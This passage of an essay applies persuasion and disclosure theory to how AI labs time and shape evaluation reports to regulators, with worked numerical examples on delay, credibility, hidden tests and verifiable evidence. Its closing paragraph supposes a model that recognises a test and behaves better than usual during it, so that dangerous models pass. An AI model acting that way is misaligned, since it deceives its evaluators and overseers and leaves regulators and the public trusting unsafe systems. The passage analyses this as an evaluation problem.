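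This sort of plan is not optimal for every principal who cares about the decision as well as the delay. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that if the two gains add up, so that publicity does not raise the value of a conviction, the best plan is either to concentrate on extracting delay or to wait until a fixed date and then persuade in one go. The second plan leaves the agent a surplus until that date, so a principal without commitment would again need interim reports.

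### Moving the goalposts

In *Moving the Goalposts* (2020), Jeffrey Ely and Martin Szydlowski had already studied a plan that seemed to require commitment. A principal knows how long a task will take and wants an agent to work on it for as long as possible. The agent does not know the length and gets a reward only if she works long enough. In a numerical version by Koh and colleagues, the task takes either one or two units of time, and the agent initially thinks there is an 80% chance that it takes two. At those odds she would not begin.

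In 70 cases out of 100, the principal tells the agent at the start that the task is long, and the agent gives up. In the other 30 cases the task is short 20 times and long 10 times, so its expected length is 4/3 and the agent starts work. By time 0.75 she has done enough that she would finish even a long task. In Ely and Szydlowski's plan, the principal says nothing more until that moment, then reveals the task's true length. If the task is long, its expected length jumps from 4/3 to 2, which Koh and colleagues call teleporting the goalposts.

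At time 0.75, however, the principal would rather keep quiet, because an agent who is still in doubt will keep working until time 2 to be sure of the reward, even if her task was short. The agent can foresee that the principal will keep quiet, so the promise to reveal the truth is not credible.

The alternative plan, called inching the goalposts, opens the same way, but if the task is short, the principal then reveals this at a random time. An agent who hears this works until time 1. If she hears nothing, her expectation of the task's length rises gradually from 4/3 to 2 by time 0.75. At every moment she is only just willing to continue, so she never has a surplus for the principal to exploit. The agent works for the same length of time and both sides get the same payoffs as under the original plan, so the plans differ only in whether the principal would carry them out.

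Koh and colleagues conclude that credible disclosure to an impatient agent requires frequent communication. When communication stops, the agent's payoff from acting declines while the promised disclosure gets closer. Waiting therefore becomes more attractive relative to acting, which tempts the principal to renegotiate. While the agent loses nothing by waiting, the principal can safely pause communication.

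### How far the proofs go

The proof in the August 2024 version also shows how to build a credible plan. The principal starts with its best simple recommendation and finds the last date at which the agent has a surplus. At that date, it moves the agent's belief part of the way towards each of the beliefs she would have reached in the next period, just far enough to remove the surplus. It then goes back one period and repeats this. In the lab example, the lab would have stayed silent on date 1, leaving the belief at 1/2, and disclosed everything on date 2, moving the belief to 0 or 1. Moving it halfway on date 1 gives the interim beliefs of 1/4 and 3/4.

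Because this recipe works backwards from a last date, the result is exact when there are finitely many dates. In continuous time, the August 2024 version proves an approximate result, that for any positive tolerance there is a plan from which the principal can never gain more than that amount by deviating. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that commitment is unnecessary in their setting, where time is discrete but may continue forever. Since a lab would report on particular days, the gap in the continuous-time result matters little here. The principal must also be able to produce the information the plan requires at the time it is due, which an actual lab may not be able to do.

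The June 2026 version of *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* no longer uses the name "anti-revelation principle". It refers instead to an "indirect-communication principle", which it credits to a separate 2026 paper by Koh and co-authors on persuasion in discrete time. The newer result is that the principal's best outcome can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each side's strategy is its best response at every point in the game, including points the plan was never supposed to reach. The best outcome is therefore possible without commitment, but not guaranteed. The theorem numbers have also changed. In the August 2024 version, Theorem 3 gave the condition for bare recommendations to be credible and Theorem 4 removed the need for commitment, whereas Theorems 3 and 4 in the June 2026 version concern attitudes to time.

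### Why contracts behave differently

A lab loses nothing by being unable to commit, whereas contract theory usually finds that a party does worse without commitment. Koh and colleagues contrast their result with the literature on mechanism design under limited commitment, including work by Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz (2001) and by Laura Doval and Vasiliki Skreta (2022). In that literature, the party without the information designs the rules and tries to get the informed party to reveal what it knows.

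Suppose a regulator sets a lab's reporting duties each year, and only the lab knows how much they cost. The regulator wants the lab to admit it if testing is cheap, but that would give the regulator reason to demand more next year, so the lab pretends that testing is expensive. Economists call this the ratchet effect. If the regulator could bind itself for both years, it could promise to ignore in the second year what it learned in the first. Otherwise, it may have to pay the lab more to reveal its costs or accept learning only part of the truth.

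Bester and Strausz showed that a designer in this position may do better if the informed party tells the truth only some of the time, because the designer then learns less that it could later exploit. Doval and Skreta developed a replacement for the revelation principle in which the rules specify both how much the designer will learn and what will happen.

In both settings, the regulator cannot unlearn what the lab tells it. This hurts the regulator when it designs the rules, because it cannot promise to forget what it learns, but it helps the lab when the lab designs the flow of information, because the regulator can act on what it already knows if the lab tries to postpone disclosure.

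## Who gains when the lab needs no commitment

In the problem that Koh and colleagues solve, the optimal disclosure plan is the one that gives the lab its highest expected payoff. The regulator's payoff matters only because the regulator must be willing to wait. Under the anti-revelation principle, the lab can reach its highest expected payoff without binding itself, but this does not mean the regulator or the public also benefits.

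### What the lab's best plan is worth to the regulator

If the lab gains from every extra period the regulator waits, whatever the regulator believes when it acts, then the lab's best disclosure plan leaves the regulator exactly as well off as if it had acted at the start on what it already knew. If a plan left the regulator any better off than that, the lab could delay its disclosures slightly, for example by adding a small chance that everything comes one period later. The regulator would lose a little but still wait, and the lab would gain, so the original plan could not have been the lab's best. Koh and colleagues state this zero-surplus result as a corollary in the August 2024 version of their paper.

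The regulator may still learn a great deal under such a plan, but the harm from delay cancels out the full value of the information. Hébert and Zhong find that the online platform in their model also leaves its user with no net gain. If all engagement is profitable for the platform, the user ends up with more information than she would have chosen to gather herself, and spends more time getting it. A large volume of evaluation results is therefore poor evidence that a regulator gained by waiting.

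The table below gives payoffs in the worked example, where each period of waiting subtracts 1/4 from the regulator's payoff. The last column adds a public that suffers more from delay than the regulator takes into account.

| Date of full disclosure | Regulator's payoff | Lab's payoff | Public's payoff, if each period costs it 3/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 5/8 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1.41 | 1/4 |

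Full disclosure at date 2 gives the regulator a payoff of 1/2, the same as deciding without information at date 0. Disclosing at date 1 instead would raise the regulator's payoff by 1/4 and lower the lab's by 0.41.

The public in the last column does even worse. It would also have got 1/2 from an uninformed decision at date 0, but it gets only 1/4 if the regulator waits until date 2. If a regulator underestimates the harm a model does while on sale, the lab can persuade it to wait longer than is good for the public.

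### A schedule the lab would want to break

Suppose the lab promised some time ago to disclose everything at date 1. At date 0, it would rather announce the test that leaves the regulator 75% sure at date 1, and then disclose everything at date 2. The regulator expects 1/2 whether it accepts this new plan or acts at once, and it waits because we assume an indifferent regulator does so. The lab now gets 1.41 instead of 1, and the regulator gets 1/2 instead of 3/4. Interim reports cannot protect the earlier schedule because the lab abandons it before the first report is due.

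More generally, only a plan that is best for the lab is safe from revision, and if the lab values delay, every such plan leaves the regulator with no surplus. Such a lab would therefore want to break any schedule that makes the regulator strictly better off, so someone outside the lab has to enforce it. This is an inference from two of Koh and colleagues' results, and they do not draw it themselves. In the example, the enforcer would have to penalize a breach by more than 0.41 to secure disclosure at date 1, and by more than 1.41 to secure it at date 0.

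A binding schedule does not help the regulator if the lab chooses the dates. A lab that could bind itself would pick date 2, which gives the regulator the same 1/2 as before. Similarly, Orlov and colleagues show that when drug companies delegate their trials, the resulting commitment to future testing raises the companies' profits.

### Delay and information as separate conflicts

The zero-surplus result covers labs that gain from delay, and not every lab does. Koh and colleagues sort cases by whether the principal's and agent's interests agree about timing and about information. They agree about timing if the principal is at least as impatient as the agent, and about information if the principal never loses when the agent knows more at the time of the decision. The table below gives their results for each combination, with AI examples added.

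| | Lab wants an early decision | Lab gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lab never loses from a better-informed decision | Lab discloses everything at once and the regulator gains. Case: a lab awaiting approval that expects ruinous lawsuits if its model proves dangerous | Lab discloses everything, but late and perhaps at a random date, and the regulator gains nothing. Case: a lab that cares only how long its model stays on sale before the regulator decides |
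| Lab wants a particular decision | Lab discloses part of the truth at once and the regulator may gain. Case: a lab that wants approval whether or not its model is safe | Lab trades persuasion against delay and the regulator gains nothing. Case: a lab that wants to postpone a decision about a model on sale and also to win it |

A lab can quickly go from benefiting from a regulator's delay to being hurt by it. Anthropic had the usual reason to welcome a slow regulator when it launched Fable 5, but once the model was suspended, each additional day officials deliberated cost the company sales.

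A lab that wants an early decision gains nothing by promising later information. Such a promise gives the regulator a reason to wait, and the regulator can always take what the lab has given it and wait longer. Only the content of a report can bring a decision forward, so the lab does best to disclose at the start whatever it is going to disclose. Its problem then becomes the prosecutor's one-shot problem from *Bayesian Persuasion*. The lab does not need a binding schedule, but the regulator must still believe what it says about the test it runs. Koh and colleagues mention one exception, in which the two sides could contract on more than the information itself and the lab could offer results in exchange for an early decision.

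The regulator gains nothing from one-shot persuasion when it can only approve or refuse, as in the earlier example with 30 safe models in 100. It can gain if it has more options. Suppose it allows a limited release when a model is at least as likely to be safe as dangerous, but a general release only when it is at least 90% sure the model is safe. If a general release is worth three times as much to the lab as a limited one, the lab's best test passes all 30 safe models and only about three of the 70 dangerous ones. When a model passes, the regulator is then better off allowing a release than refusing, so the test improves its decisions. A demanding standard for the outcome the lab most wants can therefore lead the lab to choose a more informative test.

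Arieli and Stewart find that a sender can do without commitment in a one-shot setting only if disclosing nothing leads to the worst of the actions that its ideal plan would produce. This condition is easy to meet under an approval regime, since a lab that sends nothing gets no approval, but it may fail under release by default, where the model can stay on sale even if the lab discloses nothing.

The one-shot result assumes that the lab can immediately produce whatever evidence it likes. In practice, changing a regulator's belief takes time. *Best Garbling is No Garbling* (2025) models this and finds that a firm that seeks approval and is harmed by delay does best to be fully transparent about its results, persuading only by choosing when to stop testing. In *Persuading while Learning*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2025) consider an impatient sender who learns about a new product one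 signal at a time while trying to get a series of customers to adopt it. This sender needs a policy for disclosure over many periods because it has little to disclose at the start. An approval case can therefore involve interim reports even when the lab wants an immediate answer.

### A lab with a preferred date

A lab may want the decision to come at some date between the earliest and the latest possible. For example, it might profit from its current model until a successor is ready, and then be content to see the old one restricted. *Accelerator and Brake* (Chen and Liu, 2026) studies a principal with this kind of preference.

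In the model, an agent works on a project that may or may not be feasible and decides when to give it up for a safe alternative. The principal privately knows whether success would be worth a lot or a little to the agent. She wants him to keep trying for a while, but not to persist with a project that can't succeed. Her best plan needs at most two disclosures. Before her preferred date, she may reveal with some probability that success is worth little, and if he hears nothing, he becomes more optimistic and continues. After that date, she may reveal with some probability that success is worth a lot, and if he hears nothing, he becomes more pessimistic and stops.

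Whether the principal needs commitment depends on what the agent would do unprompted. If he would work past her preferred date, she can implement her best plan without commitment. If he would stop too early, she has to motivate him with promises, and Chen and Liu find that she then needs commitment. They state that the result of Koh and colleagues does not extend to their setting. A likely reason is that the agent in Chen and Liu's model also learns from whether the project has succeeded so far, which the principal does not control. A preferred date alone cannot explain the difference, since Koh and colleagues allow any preferences over timing.

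If the parallel holds, a lab facing a patient regulator would not need a binding schedule, but a lab whose regulator was about to restrict its model would benefit from being able to commit to one. The regulator might benefit too, but only if the schedule gave it more than it would get by acting at once.

### Labs that care about more than delay

The argument so far assumes that the lab wants only time, but a lab may also share the regulator's aims. In the worked example, suppose the lab adds to its own payoff some multiple of the regulator's. It will choose disclosure at date 1 over date 2 if the multiple is above about 1.66, because the regulator's gain of 1/4, times the multiple, then exceeds the lab's own loss of 0.41. It will choose date 0 only if the multiple is above 4. A lab that cares enough about the regulator's payoff therefore gives the regulator a surplus without any enforcement.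 Below 1.66, the lab still chooses date 2, as it would if it did not care about the regulator at all.

Agreement between the two sides in the cases that matter most is not enough either. In the June 2026 version of their paper, Koh and colleagues consider a central bank that wants investors to wait if the economy is overheating and to act quickly if it is contracting. Investors always dislike delay, so the two sides agree about timing in a contraction. Yet the bank does not announce all contractions at once. If it did, investors who heard nothing would infer that the economy was strong, have nothing useful left to learn, and invest immediately. The bank therefore spreads out the bad news and saves the worst for last, because the worst news is the most valuable to investors and gives them the most reason to wait. The investors have no interim surplus at any point. A lab that wanted quick action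 only on its dangerous models could have a similar reason to hold back bad results.

Labs may also want to be trusted, especially if they expect to bring more models before the same regulator. Breaking the promise to disclose at date 1 gains the lab 0.41 once. If the regulator responds by acting at date 0 on the lab's next model, the lab gets 0 from that model instead of 1, so it should keep the promise unless it discounts the next model's payoff by more than about 59%. The regulator loses nothing by responding this way if the alternative is the lab's best plan, since both are worth 1/2 to the regulator. The lab has less reason to keep its promise if it expects to leave the market or be overtaken by rivals.

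*Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026) shows that a receiver who monitors how often a sender uses each message gives the sender only partial commitment. A regulator that expects one model in five to be dangerous would notice if a lab called every model safe. But it could not tell from frequencies alone if the lab called the right number of models dangerous but picked the wrong ones. Partial commitment makes the lab more persuasive, which does not necessarily benefit the regulator.

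A lab may sincerely want a rule for the whole industry and still be unwilling to follow it alone. Suppose a lab gives the regulator's payoff the same weight as its own, and half of its gain from delay comes from taking a rival's customers. If it alone moved its disclosure from date 2 to date 1, it would lose 0.41, which is more than the 0.25 the regulator would gain. If the rival had to move too, the lab would lose only 0.21, so it would support the common rule. But once the rule was in place, the lab would gain 0.41 by breaking it and the regulator would lose only 0.25, so the lab would break the rule if it were voluntary.

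### If the regulator designs the disclosure

If the regulator could decide which tests happen and when it sees the results, it would choose the top row of the first table, or the earliest row that the testing allowed. It would also want a different interim report, one that may make further waiting unnecessary. A lab that values delay wants an interim report just informative enough to make its later promises credible. The lab in the example avoids a test that leaves the regulator 90% sure at date 1, because that result would end the wait.

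Regulators seldom have that much control, since the lab has the model and usually runs most of the tests, but they may still be able to refuse to wait. The lab's best plan leaves the regulator no better off than acting at date 0, so the regulator could announce that it will act then unless the lab arranges full disclosure for date 1. The lab would get 1 by agreeing and 0 by refusing, so if it believed the announcement, it would agree and the regulator would get 3/4.

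The lab would naturally reply by offering slightly more than nothing. It could propose a 10% chance of full disclosure at date 1, and otherwise an interim report at date 1 and full disclosure at date 2. This offer is worth 0.525 to the regulator, so a regulator that considered only the current model would accept it rather than settle for 0.5. To get 0.75, the regulator, rather than the lab, must be able to make a commitment, which is to reject such offers.

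In approval cases, a regulator can make a similar commitment by fixing its standard of evidence in advance. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* describes a regime in Henry and Ottaviani's work in which the approver commits to an acceptance threshold. In another regime, the company stops testing as soon as approval is just worthwhile for the approver. The paper notes that if waiting made the approver worse off and it could decide at any time, it would decide immediately, without waiting for test results, and persuasion would fail completely. A higher standard may therefore help the company as well, by giving the approver a reason to wait for the results.

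In some settings, a regulator would not need commitment. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) reviews work by Glazer and Rubinstein on a decision maker who hears a claim about several features of a situation and can verify only one before choosing between two actions. The decision maker would follow the best decision rule even without having promised to. Sher extended a related result to more than two actions, under a condition on how the two sides' payoffs relate. But these results concern single decisions about evidence that already exists, so they offer little reassurance to a regulator who has trouble refusing to wait for future evidence.

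A regulator could also take custody of the results. Buhai (2025) studies a protocol in which a public custodian holds a sealed record and reviews it on known dates. If the record stays sealed after a review, observers can rule out every state of the world in which the custodian would have released it. They learn less from a lab's silence when they don't know whether any results exist or when anyone will next review them.

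A regulator that designs the rules must also allow for not knowing how a technology will turn out. Koh (2025) summarises separate research on emerging technologies, which finds that worst-case payoffs can be arbitrarily poor without robust regulation. Weak but growing optimism leads to these outcomes by encouraging excessive risk-taking. A long run of mildly reassuring interim reports could produce that kind of optimism, even if every report were true.

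## Assumptions of the principle that labs and regulators may not meet

The proof of the anti-revelation principle assumes that the lab can run any test at any date, that the regulator sees each result as it is, and that only the regulator's belief changes in the meantime. Real labs and regulators meet some of these conditions only partly and others hardly at all.

### Reports that may be false

Koh and colleagues assume that the regulator sees the outcome of every test the lab announces. If the lab could write whatever it liked in its report, the report would be cheap talk, the economists' term for a message that the sender can send whatever the truth is and that doesn't itself affect the sender's payoff.

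A lab that cares only about delay might still tell the truth. In the worked example, the regulator waits until date 2 whether the lab reports a flag or a clean result at date 1, so the lab gains nothing by misreporting. But a lab that also wants a favourable decision would report a clean result every time. The regulator would foresee this and ignore the report. Its belief would then stay at one half, and it would again have the surplus that gives the lab a reason to postpone.

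A lab can still persuade the regulator if the regulator expects it to misreport a small share of results. In the earlier approval regime, the lab's best test passes all 30 safe models in 100 and 30 of the 70 dangerous ones, so the regulator is only just willing to approve a model that passes. If the regulator expects the lab to rewrite one failure in ten as a pass, only 30 of the 64 reported passes would be safe models, and it would approve nothing. The lab can recover by choosing a stricter test that passes about 37% of dangerous models instead of 43%, because the rewritten failures then bring the number of dangerous models reported as passing back to 30. If the regulator expects the lab to rewrite more than three failures in seven, no test is strict enough.

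*Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* shows that, with repeated communication, a very patient sender whose payoff does not depend on the true state can do as well as with full commitment. The receiver divides time into blocks and expects each message to appear a fixed number of times in each block. Once the sender has used up its quota of "safe", the receiver treats any further "safe" as a different message. This result holds only for a fairly loose definition of equilibrium. Using a stricter one, Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos found in 2022 that repetition does not help such a sender at all.

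The method also needs many reports, and labs release few frontier models. If one model in five is dangerous, an honest lab would still call ten models in a row safe about 11% of the time. The chance falls to about 1% for 20 in a row, but by then the regulator would have made 20 decisions on reports it could not trust.

### Evidence a regulator can check

A lab may be able to hand over records that the regulator can check, such as complete test transcripts. It can then be vague or silent, but it cannot lie. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that under these conditions a lab may be unable to hide anything by staying silent. Suppose models have safety grades from 1 to 10, and the regulator allows wider use the higher it thinks the grade is. A lab whose model has a 10 will prove it, because the regulator would allow narrower use if the lab said anything vaguer. A silent lab's model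 therefore has a 9 at most, so a lab with a 9 will prove that too, and so on down the scale. The regulator ends up assuming that a silent lab's model has a 1.

This unravelling depends on the regulator having finely graded responses. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that it can fail when the receiver has only a few actions to choose from. Suppose the ten grades are equally likely and the regulator approves any model with an expected grade of at least 7. A lab with any grade from 4 upwards can then prove that its grade is "at least 4". Those grades average 7, so the regulator approves, and even a lab with a 10 has no reason to say more. The regulator approves 70 models in 100, but would approve only 40 if it knew every grade.

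No test designed in advance could win the lab more than 70 approvals, so the lab does as well with checkable evidence as it would with commitment. Titova and Zhang prove that evidence matches commitment exactly when one of the sender's best committed plans meets two conditions. The plan must lead to a definite action in each state, and it must never give the sender less than it could get by proving the state. The prosecutor's best plan in *Bayesian Persuasion* fails the first condition because the investigation returns "guilty" for innocent defendants only some of the time. If the prosecutor already knew the truth and could only prove it or withhold it, the judge would convict 30 defendants in 100 instead of 60.

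The regulator must also know that the lab has evidence to disclose. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, a perfect test exists, and the lab discloses only clean results. If the regulator is sure that the lab has run the test, silence proves that the model is dangerous. If the regulator thinks there is a 60% chance that the lab has run it, silence raises the estimated probability of danger to only 0.2/0.52, or about 38%. A lab can be silent for an innocent reason, as Anthropic was during the seven months it took to notice the January 2026 incident.

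Silence can be good news as well as bad. In Koh and colleagues' central bank example, the bank discloses middling economic conditions first and widens the range it discloses over time, so investors who continue to hear nothing conclude that the economy is either very weak or very strong. The paper compares this with public companies that reaffirm their earnings guidance when results are within the expected range, so that investors take silence to mean results are far below or far above that range.

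Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021) tested experimentally how commitment interacts with verifiable evidence. In theory, commitment makes a sender more informative when receivers cannot verify the messages, because they would otherwise disbelieve them. When receivers can verify the messages, commitment makes the sender less informative, because it lets the sender avoid unravelling. Subjects broadly reacted as predicted, although some senders underreacted to commitment, communicating too much when their information was verifiable and too little when it was not. If a regulator can already check a lab's evidence, letting the lab commit to a disclosure plan of its own design could therefore reduce what the regulator learns.

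### Tests the regulator never hears about

A lab may run more tests than it reports, even if every report is true. In the model of Dai and colleagues, both sides see the result of the sender's public experiment, but only the sender knows how many more it can run. The outcomes it chooses to disclose are genuine, but the receiver never sees the others. Drug trials that companies conduct after approval motivated the paper. Merck, for example, delayed releasing data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

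In the paper's main example, the receiver has three actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. For a regulator and a lab, these could be refusing a release, allowing a limited one and allowing a general one. The regulator allows a limited release if the model is at least one-third likely to be safe, and a general release if it is at least two-thirds likely. Suppose 25 models in 100 are safe. The lab's best public test passes all 25 and 50 of the 75 dangerous ones. A model that passes is exactly one-third likely to be safe, so it gets a limited release, and the lab's average payoff per model is 1.5.

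The lab can then secretly run a perfect test on each model that passed and disclose the result only when the model is safe. If the regulator suspects nothing, the 25 safe models move up to a general release, the 50 dangerous ones keep their limited release, and the lab's average rises to 1.75. But if the regulator even slightly suspects that the lab is doing this, it will infer that a model without the extra proof is less than one-third likely to be safe, and will refuse it. If the regulator is certain that the lab always runs the secret test, only the 25 safe models are released, and the lab's average is 0.75, the same as under full disclosure.

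Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the sender could not gain by revealing any of the states that the belief leaves possible. Their result covers settings where the sender always prefers a higher action and the receiver's best action rises with the state. If the best public test produces only credible beliefs, the sender can reach its commitment payoff however uncertain the receiver is about hidden tests. If the test produces a belief that is not credible, such as one-third in the example, the sender falls short of that payoff in every equilibrium for some patterns of uncertainty. The prosecutor's beliefs are all credible because a conviction is already the best outcome available. Hidden tests are therefore less of an obstacle to a lab whose regulator can only approve or refuse than to a lab hoping for an upgrade.

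The problem disappears if everyone knows how many extra tests the lab can run. If the limit is four, the lab can run four tests that could not reveal anything and disclose them all, which proves that it has hidden nothing. A lab probably could not do this for AI evaluations. It can easily repeat a test on a model, so a regulator would need someone to count every run.

Arieli and Stewart found that a sender with hidden tests can still do as well as with full commitment. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference in results to what the receiver may believe after an unexpected disclosure. Arieli and Stewart's solution allows any belief, whereas Dai and colleagues require the receiver to rule out whatever the disclosed evidence rules out. Their requirement seems to describe a regulator better, since a regulator could not easily dismiss a genuine proof of safety just because it was unexpected.

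The anti-revelation principle is difficult to apply here because an interim report has to change the regulator's belief by a particular amount. A regulator that suspects hidden bad results will discount a clean report, so it will see less value in acting at once than the plan requires. In the example, this suspicion hurts the lab, and the regulator may benefit if the lab responds by disclosing more.

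### A danger that changes during the wait

In the main model of Koh and colleagues, the state is fixed and only information about it changes. Orlov and colleagues also let public conditions change. Their main application is a drug already on the market that the regulator may recall. A recall is worth θX − I, where θ is the drug's hidden quality (here, how harmful it is), X reflects public news and moves at random, and I is the fixed cost of a recall. The company cannot pay the regulator to hold off, but it can decide which further trials to run and when.

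For example, let θ be 2 for a harmful drug and 0 for a harmless one, let I be 1, and let the regulator's belief that the drug is harmful be 30%. For simplicity, suppose the regulator recalls the drug whenever the expected benefit is above zero. (In the full model it would require a larger benefit, because waiting for public news has value.) When X is 1, a recall is worth 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the company says nothing. If X rises to 2, a recall is worth 0.2, so the company responds with a noisy trial. The trial has a one-in-15 chance of proving harm and otherwise lowers the regulator's belief to 25%, at which a recall is worth exactly zero. If X then rises to 2.5, another trial lowers the belief to 20%, unless it proves harm. The chance of a recall so far is only one in eight, although the drug had a 30% chance of being harmful.

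This is the pipetting described earlier. On average it does not benefit the regulator, because every trial that fails to prove harm leaves the regulator just willing to do what the company wants. The company would do better by promising full disclosure later, but if it cannot commit, the promise is credible only when the two sides' interests are close. In the full model, if bad news accumulates, the interests of a company that starts by pipetting may move close enough to the regulator's to make the promise credible. The company then runs a highly informative trial and withdraws a harmful drug before the regulator asks. Orlov and colleagues say that anecdotal evidence from recalls fits this pattern.

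An AI model on sale resembles the drug. Its hidden tendencies may be fixed, but the harm they could do grows as more people use the model and connect it to more tools, and as outsiders publish ways around its safeguards. A regulator can observe much of this without the lab's help. A lab that strongly wants to keep its model on the market would then have reason to release just enough reassuring information each time the public evidence worsened.

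Orlov and colleagues' model assumes that θ stays fixed, so it does not cover AI models that keep improving. Each update may create a danger that did not exist when the lab ran its last test. In the earlier example, a clean test result lowered the regulator's belief that the model was dangerous from 20% to about 3%. If updates have a 5% chance each month of making a safe model dangerous, that belief should rise to about 28% after six months without further evidence.

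If its model keeps changing, a lab can let its old reports go out of date, which weakens Koh and Sanguanmoo's argument that reports constrain the lab because it cannot take them back. As an old report loses value, the regulator has less reason to act on it, and the lab may again be able to offer the regulator less in return for waiting longer.

The June 2026 version of Koh and colleagues' paper extends their method to facts that emerge over time, provided nobody can test for a fact before it exists. One of its examples is a worker wondering whether an email has arrived, much like a regulator wondering whether a model in training has acquired a dangerous skill. Orlov and colleagues' model is another example, but the extension finds the best plan for a sender that can commit, so it does not by itself close the gap that Orlov and colleagues found.

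That gap may also have causes other than changing conditions. In Orlov and colleagues' two-period version, the company designs its second test after the regulator has waited, whereas under the anti-revelation principle the lab announces the next test before the regulator waits. They also consider only equilibria in which behaviour depends only on current conditions and beliefs, so the regulator cannot punish the company merely for breaking a promise. A lab that announced each test in advance might close part of the gap even while conditions changed, although this is a conjecture.

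### Evidence that takes time to produce

In the worked example, the lab could choose exactly how far each test would move the regulator's belief. An actual lab can use only the evidence it can gather by each disclosure date. If its early tests are too weak, the regulator keeps the surplus that tempts the lab to postpone.

In *Slow persuasion*, Escudé and Sinander (2023) study a sender who can produce evidence only up to a maximum rate. The typical size of a movement in the receiver's belief p is proportional to p(1 − p), so the same effort moves a belief of 50% almost three times as far as a belief of 90%. They prove that a slower sender provides less information overall, rather than the same information over a longer period, because it discounts the distant benefit of persuading the receiver and is affected by the receiver's decisions in the meantime. As the limit on speed relaxes, the outcome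 approaches that of ordinary persuasion.

In another case, the two sides want the same thing but start with different beliefs. Without a speed limit, the sender would disclose everything, confident that the evidence would settle the disagreement. With a tight enough limit, it provides only part of the information, because partial evidence leaves each side influenced by its starting belief. A lab and a regulator might both want to keep dangerous models off the market and disagree only about how common such models are. Aligning their interests, for example through liability, would then not be enough to secure full disclosure.

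The principle accommodates expensive evaluations more easily than slow ones. Koh and colleagues consider a cost proportional to the reduction in uncertainty at each moment. The expected total then depends only on the beliefs at the start and the end, so an interim report moves some of the cost earlier without raising the expected total. But real evaluations have fixed costs, such as preparing tasks and hiring specialists, so ten small rounds would probably cost more than one large one.

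A cap on the flow of information is harder to accommodate, because a plan to send only "keep waiting" messages and then reveal everything requires a sudden jump that the cap may forbid. Koh and colleagues' method still gives the exact answer if the best plan uses the full capacity throughout, as it does for the online platform in Hébert and Zhong's model. In that model the user, rather than the platform, limits the flow, so the closest parallel is a regulator with too few staff to read what it receives.

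Evidence that arrives slowly is less of a concern when the lab is in a hurry. In *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, a firm seeking approval chooses transparency even though it could blur its results in any way, including ways that depend on the date and on past results.

### Decisions the regulator can revisit

The principle concerns a regulator that makes one irreversible choice. Such a regulator has a reason to wait, because once it acts it cannot use information that arrives later. A regulator that could restrict a model today and lift the restriction tomorrow without losing anything would do what seemed best each day. It would benefit from future disclosures whether or not it restricted the model, so the lab could not delay a restriction by promising more information.

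Escudé and Sinander find that commitment over time has no value for the sender in their model, where the receiver can choose a new action in every period. They contrast this with persuasion models in which the receiver's action ends the game, where such commitment does have value.

The anti-revelation principle assumes that the regulator's decision is irreversible, which is only partly true of AI regulation. The American suspension of Fable 5 was temporary, but Anthropic could not recover the sales it lost. Allowing a lab to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is close to irreversible because anyone can copy them. The principle is therefore a better guide to decisions about open-weight releases than to decisions about models that stay on the lab's own servers.

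A regulator that makes many decisions can also choose how firmly to bind itself. In *Adversarial Elicitation*, Iakovlev (2026) finds that full commitment may be a mistake for a decision-maker who relies on unverifiable reports and wants to do well even in the worst equilibrium. If she commits fully to a rule, the informed party may send meaningless messages, so she can guarantee herself no more than she could without communication.

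In Iakovlev's simplest example, the informed party always wants a higher action, between 0 and 1. Half the time the decision-maker follows a rule that gives 0 for the message "low" and 1 for "high", and otherwise she uses her own judgement. The informed party will use both messages only if they are equally attractive, so when she uses her own judgement she must offset the rule by choosing 1 after "low" and 0 after "high". She would choose those extremes only if she were certain of the state, so the messages must reveal it completely, though in reverse. A real regulator could hardly run a scheme in which safe labs report danger, but the example shows how some discretion can make reports informative. In Iakovlev's best scheme, the decision-maker follows the rule in most cases and uses discretion in only a few.

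### Other sources and other regulators

The principle assumes that the lab controls everything the regulator learns. Government institutes and independent evaluators weaken that control, which can help the regulator even if the lab does not change its behavior. In the worked example, suppose an outside evaluator has a fixed chance in each period of establishing whether the model is dangerous. If the chance is one half, the regulator is willing to wait even with the evaluator as its only source of information, so a lab that values delay does not need to disclose anything. If the chance is three-quarters, the expected wait is 4/3 periods and the regulator's expected payoff is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, compared with 0.5 under the lab's best plan.

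The regulator gets a surplus without binding the lab, but only if the evaluator is independent of the lab. An evaluator that depends on the lab for early access, as AISI did with Mythos 5.1, is partly another way for the lab to control information.

Several regulators may also receive the same report and weigh delay differently. In the worked example, the date-1 report leaves a regulator that loses 1/4 per period indifferent between acting and waiting. A more patient regulator that loses only 1/8 would get 0.625 by acting on the report and 0.75 by waiting, so it would keep a surplus that the lab could try to exploit. To remove that surplus, the lab would have to make the patient regulator 87.5% sure, but the same report would lead the less patient one to act immediately. The lab could send each regulator a different report, but this would work only if the regulators did not share their reports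 with each other.

The principle also assumes that the regulator knows how the lab values delay. Whether the regulator can trust a recommendation to keep waiting on its own depends on whether each extra month of delay is worth more or less to the lab than the last. The regulator may not know this, and the lab itself may not know how much a month's delay will be worth once a rival releases its next model.

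### When the lab cannot find out

Finally, the principle assumes that the lab can eventually produce conclusive evidence, or at least evidence as good as its plan requires. GPT-6 Astra's ambiguous refusals and the January incident that Anthropic overlooked in its own records cast doubt on this.

The principle still holds when testing has known limits. If both sides know that even the best testing would leave the regulator right only 90% of the time, they can treat "what the best testing would find" as the unknown state and reason as before. The information is worth less, so the regulator will accept less delay to get it. In the worked example, the longest average delay the regulator would accept falls from 2 periods to (0.9 − 0.5)/0.25 = 1.6.

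Limits that the regulator does not know about are more damaging. If the regulator believed that full disclosure would make it certain, it would wait until date 2 and get 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, less than the 0.5 it would have got by acting at the start, even though the lab kept every promise.

A model that recognises a test and behaves better than usual during it could mislead both sides in this way. The test in the earlier example flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If half of all dangerous models recognise the test and behave as a safe model would, it flags only half of the dangerous models. The chance of danger after a clean result is then 0.10/0.82, or about 12%, but a regulator unaware of the problem would put it at about 3%.

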